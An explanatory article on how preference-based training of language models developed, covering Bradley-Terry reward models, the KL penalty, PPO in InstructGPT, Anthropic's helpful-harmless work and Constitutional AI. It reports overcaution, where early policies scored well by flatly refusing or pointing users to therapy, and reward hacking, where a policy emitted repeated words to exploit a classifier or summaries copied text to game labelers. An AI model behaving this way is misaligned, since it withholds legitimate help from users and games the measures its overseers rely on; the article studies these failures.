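# From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1: how preference-based training of language models changed, and why

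## Background: preferences, rewards and policies

Preference-based training turns a language model, which at first only predicts text, into an assistant that does what its users ask. People judge which of two responses to a request is better, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI brought the approach to wide notice in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 that followed instructions. By January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, several published methods had dropped parts of the InstructGPT procedure, and the reward in R1's main training stage came from programs that checked answers. Most of the methods in between use the same few terms and the same two formulas, which predate InstructGPT.

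### What a base model does

A base model is a language model whose only training is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training runs through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and raises the probability that the model gives to each token that actually came next. To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

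π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prediction objective does not refer to a request or to the person making it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, illustrates the problem with a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories. This is a reasonable prediction, since a writing prompt on a web page may well be part of a list. The researchers chose the prompt to show this failure, but they did not cherry-pick the output.

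Making models larger did not solve the problem by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice GPT-3's parameters, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an online gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 base model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

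A base model often has the knowledge a user wants, and the user can sometimes get at it by writing the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. Two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to write the best such opening for GPT-3, and each spent an hour on it. Post-training, which covers all the training that turns a base model into a usable assistant or reasoning model, spares the user this work. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

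The obvious first step is to have people write good responses and train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on better text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) identifies three problems with this approach. The objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good. And when the model is in use, it has to continue its own text, which can drift away from the examples it was trained on. Optimising directly for quality could address all three problems, provided that someone can define quality.

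### Policies, responses and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. When a language model is trained this way, the model itself is the policy, because it gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

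A robot or a game-playing program acts thousands of times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Lambert explains that the usual set-up for language models is much simpler. The entire response counts as one action, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. A response of three hundred tokens receives a single number as its reward, which doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. InstructGPT's training therefore included a value model, which predicts from a partial response the reward that the finished response will receive.

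Training can be online or offline. In online training, the current policy writes new responses, which are scored as training goes on. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, so the policy's own new mistakes are never scored. The papers of 2017 to 2020 use the two words differently, to describe whether people keep labelling new samples while the policy trains or finish before it starts. In their offline runs, the policy still writes new responses, and only the human labels are fixed.

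### From comparisons to scores

Most requests have no formula for a good answer, so the reward has to come from human judgement. Asking labelers to score responses out of ten worked badly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), because two good labelers often used the scale differently and scores drifted as the model changed. It is easier to say which of two responses is better. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one.

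The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts such pairs into scores. It gives each response A a score r_A and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

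In practice the labels are known and the scores are not. A reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, learns the scores by minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

over all the pairs. If the reward model gives A and B the scores above and the labeler did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update pulls the two scores closer together. After enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen, which matters because reinforcement learning consumes far more responses than people could label. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labels for a task, and their policy trained on two million responses.

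The formula gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a group of labelers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in quality grows, but tired or careless people make mistakes even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random.

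### The objective with a KL penalty

A learned reward is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a policy trained only to maximise the expected reward soon produces text unlike it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this kind of training, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and no other constraint. The policy settled on strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and on average the classifier rated its output 99.97% likely to be positive.

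The remedy is a second term. A frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, serves as an anchor, and the policy pays a charge for moving away from it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

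Suppose training has raised the probability of response A, which has a score of 1.5, from 1% to 10%. The logarithm of that tenfold increase is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty on A is 0.23, which leaves 1.27 of the reward; with β at 1, the penalty is 2.3, which is more than the reward. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to where it began, so human preferences change it only a little, while a small β lets the policy move toward high-scoring responses even where the reward model is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and in their style experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing to a single stock response.

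Most later methods start from this objective. In theory, it has an exact solution, which the argument for direct preference optimization uses.

### Robots, prose style and summaries

The first of the experiments that led to InstructGPT used simulated robots and Atari games, not language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the system came close to conventional reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on all eight robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed, and the system never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. Each result with real human labels came from a single run. More strikingly, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward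 function. This took 900 comparisons, which a person could make in less than an hour.

The same experiments provided early evidence that stale labels can cause problems. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

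Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, people read a book excerpt and picked the best of four continuations, looking for either positive, happy text or vivid physical description. Five thousand of these choices were enough to train a model that labelers preferred to the same model without this training 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on description. Collecting labels during training did not improve results on these tasks.

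Summarisation was harder. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, yet labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were looking for copied text as a quick check of accuracy, and concluded that the labels did not measure the quality they had in mind. Collecting new labels during training did seem to help on this task. Labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed set of labels 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction, though the researchers warned that comparisons between runs were noisy. They also reported a coding error that reversed the reward while training still pushed the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model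 learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. The labelers now compared summaries in pairs and in large batches. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries, but after a correction for length, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the feedback still won about 65% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries.

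That result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well imitation would have done on the same budget. Second, the reward model could still be exploited. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with summaries the labelers judged worse.

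### The methods to come

InstructGPT combined these parts into a three-stage pipeline: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The last stage needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The list gives when each method appeared and what it removed.

- March 2022, InstructGPT: removed nothing, and set the pipeline that the others cut down.
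- December 2022, Constitutional AI: human labels for harmlessness, with a language model's judgements in their place.
- May 2023, DPO (direct preference optimization): the separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning loop with it.
- October 2023, IPO (identity preference optimization): the Bradley-Terry assumption.
- February 2024, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization): the preference pairs, since single responses marked good or bad suffice.
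- February 2024, GRPO (group relative policy optimization): the value model.
- February 2024, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), as applied to preference training: the value model, together with much of PPO's other machinery.
- March 2024, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization): the reference model and the separate supervised stage.
- May 2024, SimPO (simple preference optimization): the reference model.
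- November 2024, Tülu 3: the learned reward model, on tasks where a program can check the answer.
- January 2025, DeepSeek-R1: the learned reward model for reasoning tasks and, in the variant R1-Zero, supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

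## InstructGPT and the case for reinforcement learning on human judgements

In March 2022, OpenAI's alignment team argued for reinforcement learning on the ground that people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one. The team proposed to learn that judgement from examples, then train the language model to score well on it. When OpenAI announced the models in January, it said it used preferences as the reward because the problems were "complex and subjective" and simple automatic metrics captured them only in part. In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, a rival AI company, gave a similar reason in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise and automate.

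OpenAI also had a commercial reason to train on human judgements. It sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets customers' programs send prompts to a model, and the customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. In a sample of prompts that labelers sorted by type, about 57% were generation or brainstorming and about 18% were classification or question answering. Public natural language processing (NLP) datasets had nearly the opposite emphasis, because researchers had designed them around tasks that a metric can score.

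Two projects, FLAN and T0, had already turned such datasets into instructions and trained models on them. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the FLAN version 78% of the time and to those of the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the labelers' 13,000 or so demonstrations. The test favoured InstructGPT because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, but those were the prompts that mattered to OpenAI.

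### From customer prompts to a reward model

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, because it rarely followed them, so labelers wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in January 2021 on the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Later prompts came from customers who used the model there. OpenAI notified them that it could use their prompts for training, removed personal details, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

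About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, did the labeling. For the supervised stage, they wrote responses to 12,725 prompts, most of which they had also written. The baseline model trained on this data for 16 passes. Its next-token loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings of its responses kept improving, so the loss was evidently a poor guide to what the labelers liked.

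For the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the pairs in a ranking:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the response that the labeler ranked higher in a pair, y_l is the other, and the sum runs over all pairs for the prompt x. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same response repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update solved this and meant the model had to process each response only once.

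OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and the next stage would have needed much more compute. Before that stage, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, which left the predicted preferences unchanged.

### How PPO changes the policy

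The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. The policy started from a supervised model and generated 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt. The reward model scored each response, and the PPO algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published PPO in 2017.

A score for the whole response has to become a signal for each token. The KL penalty already has this form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each token therefore carries its own charge:

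charge at token t = β × log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t))

where y_<t stands for the tokens before t and π_SFT is the supervised model, which serves as the reference model. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If training has doubled a token's probability, the charge is 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014. The score from the reward model arrives only at the last token. Labelers' ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both at 0 and at 2.

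To divide up that final score, PPO relies on the value model, which in InstructGPT was another 6-billion-parameter network that began as a copy of the reward model. The change in its prediction from one token to the next gives a first estimate of the token's contribution:

δ_t = reward at t + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. After "The capital is", the value model predicts a reward of 0.6, and after the next token, "Sydney", it predicts 0.1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the δ for "Sydney" is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so PPO attributes the bad answer mostly to that token rather than to the words before it. Because the value model's predictions are imperfect, PPO combines each token's δ with those of later tokens to get the token's advantage, A_t, which estimates how much better or worse the response turned out than predicted.

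The policy should now make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. The danger is a step that is too large, because the advantages describe responses written by the policy as it was before the step. PPO measures how far the policy has moved with a ratio,

ρ_t = π_new(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

and maximises

min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t),

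where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the policy wrote it and its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.60 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing further to gain below 0.40. The minimum keeps the correction working in the other direction: when an update has pushed a good token's probability down by mistake, the objective still rewards bringing it back.

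In each round the policy wrote 512 responses. PPO split them into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy after each group. By the eighth update the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the responses, which is why the ratio and clipping are necessary. But they limit changes only within a round. Small changes can add up over the roughly 500 rounds of a run, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

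### The alignment tax

PPO in this form improved the ratings but made the models worse than GPT-3 at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning capability lost in making a model behave as its users intend. They worried that if aligned models were less capable, companies would have a reason to deploy unaligned ones.

Their remedy was to keep rehearsing the original task. During reinforcement learning they mixed in text from GPT-3's pretraining data, which gave the full objective

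maximise E[r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × E_pretrain[log π(x)]

The last term is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, with weight γ = 27.8. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to it.

The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better in every row.

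| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mix clearly helped, but the paper's summary, "minimal performance regressions", understates the loss on DROP. Most of that loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. InstructGPT came closer to GPT-3 when the prompt included a few worked examples, matching it on SQuADv2 and coming within two points of it on DROP.

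Ouyang and colleagues also tried to recover the lost scores by strengthening the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual coefficient, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text also covers material outside those prompts.

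### What labelers preferred, and what the comparison shows

In the main evaluation, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of instruction following. The test prompts suited InstructGPT because customers had written them for its predecessors, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

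InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, the result that bears most directly on reinforcement learning. This shows that rankings and PPO together improved on demonstrations alone, but not that PPO was necessary, because InstructGPT also drew on 33,000 ranked prompts that the supervised model had not learned from. OpenAI could instead have trained a model to imitate the responses that labelers ranked highest. The paper mentions this kind of method among several alternatives for future work.

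The labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model trained on some of them predicted the choices of others in the same pool with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those it was trained on. New labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. These checks make it unlikely that the model had just learned the quirks of a few individuals, though the new labelers came from the same two vendors.

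Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to write biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

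Many of InstructGPT's failures follow from what its training rewarded. Learning to follow instructions better also made it better at following harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested hiding items and switching bar codes, while GPT-3 only produced more questions. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It hedged too much as well, answering a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin with a list of unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused the hedging by telling labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty.

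The improvement took little compute compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO with the pretraining mix took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Since a small fine-tuned model had beaten one 100 times its size, the researchers concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' requests. But reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, and that ratio matters more to anyone who starts from a finished base model.

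OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on its API by the time of the announcement. According to a footnote in the announcement, the deployed versions used the same human data but a "slightly different training method", so the published results describe models similar but not identical to the commercial ones.

### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had not aligned GPT-3 to human values in general. The preferences came from a small group of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Because of cost, usually only one person labelled each comparison, so the data rarely shows where people would have disagreed.

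The labelers also had to follow instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees and their contacts. The paper explicitly does not claim that researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences, and it says that no training process could satisfy everyone at once.

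During InstructGPT's training, labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned priorities that the researchers knew differed from their own. The researchers reversed the order in the final evaluations because, they wrote, truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had postponed the question of when a model should refuse a request, which depends heavily on the setting. For example, someone who asks for toxic text may be building a filter against it.

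### Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took up the postponed question a month later. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, and collected separate data for each aim. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The main datasets held about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

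Anthropic's pipeline was simpler than OpenAI's. It did not mix in pretraining text, and it replaced the supervised stage on human demonstrations with training the starting model to behave as it would if its prompt were full of example conversations. But its reward models had up to 52 billion parameters. The crowdworkers received little instruction on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

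Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A policy could therefore score well by flatly refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

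Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic than OpenAI's about the alignment tax. Their small models got worse at standard tests, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. The researchers called this an alignment bonus. It contradicts OpenAI's finding less directly than it seems to, because the two teams mostly used different tests, and Anthropic's results did not include the SQuADv2, DROP and translation tests, where InstructGPT's scores had fallen most. On HellaSwag, which both papers report, PPO without the pretraining mix lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model, while Anthropic's large models improved.

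Anthropic also collected fresh labels as its models improved. For about five weeks, crowdworkers talked to the latest policies, and roughly once a week the researchers trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. Bai and colleagues called this iterated online training, meaning that it added new human labels as well as new responses from the policy. To check that the gain didn't come just from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on helpfulness datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial model. The other drew a third of its comparisons from that model, a third from a version that returned the best of several samples, and a third from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that labels on a model's current behaviour are more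 useful than labels on its old behaviour.

The KL penalty seemed to matter much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic set its coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary, whereas InstructGPT's ratings had suffered without one. Anthropic's larger reward models may partly explain the difference, since Anthropic found larger ones harder to exploit, but neither paper tested this. Even so, after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model began to score the policy higher than an independent reward model did, an early sign of overoptimisation.

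For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explained that a small change to the policy changes the reward approximately in proportion to its size, but changes the divergence in proportion to the square of its size. If most of training involves only such small changes, they speculated, RLHF may be concentrating the model on behaviours it already has rather than teaching it new ones. That would fit OpenAI's description of InstructGPT as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do.

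Meta adopted the method the following year. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented a family of open base models and versions fine-tuned for chat, which Meta released in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with a licence that allowed commercial use. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) counts RLHF among the main differences from the first Llama. It ranks Llama 2 ahead of most other open models on tasks other than coding, but behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. By the time Llama 2 was released, three companies had built assistants using human comparisons and reinforcement learning, and outsiders could download one of them, though reproducing the training was harder.

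### The engineering burden

Supervised fine-tuning needs one model in memory, while PPO needs four: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) points out that the policy and value model are trained at the same time. The policy also has to generate new responses in every round. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 720 gigabytes. OpenAI also kept a more precise four-byte copy of the weights being trained, which adds about the same amount again, before counting gradients and optimiser state. The total would have been nearly twice as high if the reward and value models had been as large as the policy.

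Memory costs money, and unstable training also takes up researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each update, on their two smaller models. Without the pretraining mix, every run with a rate above about 0.000008 diverged (training broke down). For the 175-billion-parameter model, they could afford to test only two rates. Bai and colleagues stopped some runs early because they became unstable, and found small models the hardest to keep stable.

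Groups with smaller budgets had similar trouble. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found PPO much less stable than supervised learning, so the researchers ran their final settings from three random starting points and kept the best models. This is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it overstates how well a single run would do. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common range greatly improved training. But it also kept updates at about the same size throughout, which caused the model to gradually deteriorate late in the run.

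Many of the choices in implementing PPO look too minor to report. Lambert gives the example of a limit on response length. If the limit regularly cuts responses short, the reward model must score text unlike anything it trained on, and its scores become unpredictable. The value model can start as a copy of the reward model, as at OpenAI, or as a supervised model with a new, untrained output layer. The KL coefficient can stay fixed or adjust automatically during the run. Popular open-source tools differ widely on such details, so two teams can both report using PPO after running noticeably different procedures.

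*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) returned to the Reddit summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues and documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome, from the handling of tokens to the PPO update. With these details in place, it reproduced the original finding on how results change with model size, using a single learning rate where OpenAI had searched for a separate one at each stage. This showed that PPO results could be reproduced outside OpenAI, which invented the method, though only on one well-studied task and four years after the original experiment.

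## The case for letting models supply the preference labels

Besides the engineering for PPO, RLHF required paying people to compare responses, and one round of labelling was rarely enough. Anthropic's weekly experiment had shown that labels on a model's current behaviour are more useful than labels on its old behaviour, so a developer who wants the best results has to keep buying new ones. Changing the goal also costs money, because the existing labels may no longer fit. When Anthropic decided that its assistant should explain its refusals, the harmlessness labels it already had tended to reward refusals without explanations.

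In December 2022, Anthropic proposed taking these labels from a language model. In this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a reward model still learns from preference pairs, and the policy still trains against it. Its advocates claim that a capable model can pick the better of two responses about as well as a contractor can, faster and for much less money. Anthropic's longer-term reason was that people will need AI's help to supervise AI systems if those systems come to outperform people at some tasks.

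In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first tested whether models could identify the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs for which they had already chosen the better response, many involving subtle harms. Models with up to 52 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Larger models were more accurate, and reasoning step by step before answering improved accuracy further.

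### Constitutional AI

The "constitution" is a list of 16 written principles about harmlessness. The first stage uses them to produce training examples. It starts with an assistant trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, which readily goes along with harmful requests. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke such behaviour, and a model wrote another 140,335. For each prompt:

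1. The assistant writes a response.
2. It receives one of the principles, drawn at random, and writes a critique of its response.
3. It rewrites the response in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.

One prompt was a request for ways to steal from a grocery store, which InstructGPT had answered with advice on bar codes. The assistant first recommended taking small items while the store was busy. In its first revision, it called theft unethical and suggested food banks, and later revisions changed little. In the last critique, it said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the user had not mentioned any. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models revised nearly as well without them. They kept the critiques because they thought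 these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, the responses marked A and B, and a principle, such as one asking which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is a probability:

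p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the feedback model gives to the answers "A" and "B". If they are 0.30 and 0.10, p is 0.75. The reward model's loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss with both outcomes weighted:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

With p at 0.75, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 higher than B, but with p at 1, it keeps falling as A's lead grows. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, p was usually near 0 or 1. Training on these labels made the final policy's responses more extreme, so the researchers limited p to between 0.4 and 0.6.

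This procedure yielded 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the reward model's training data. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as in Anthropic's earlier work.

In the main test, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better response. They rated the policies trained with AI labels as much more harmless than a policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The policies trained with AI labels almost never evaded a question.

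But the test favoured the new method. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer when both were equally harmless, and the older human labels predated that instruction. The AI-labelled policies also began reinforcement learning from the model trained on revisions, while the human-labelled policy began from a base model. The experiment shows that the whole method beat old human labels at a new goal, but not how human labels collected under the new instructions would have done. AI labels could also be overoptimised, so that a policy trained for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

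### Google's comparison of the two kinds of label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (September 2023). They took pairs that people had already labelled, from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and had PaLM 2 Large label them again. They then trained one reward model and one policy on each set of labels, using the smallest PaLM 2. The table gives human evaluators' verdicts before and after a statistical correction for response length.

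| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels | Human labels, length-corrected | AI labels, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

When evaluators compared the two policies, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is no detectable difference. AI labels gave clearly better results only on harmlessness. Both this result and Anthropic's involve harmlessness labels from Anthropic's loosely instructed crowdworkers, so the advantage may come as much from weak human labels as from good AI ones.

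The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels, both for summaries (79% versus 74%) and for helpful dialogue (76% versus 68%). The policies trained with them still performed about equally well, which suggests that accuracy on held-out pairs is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be.

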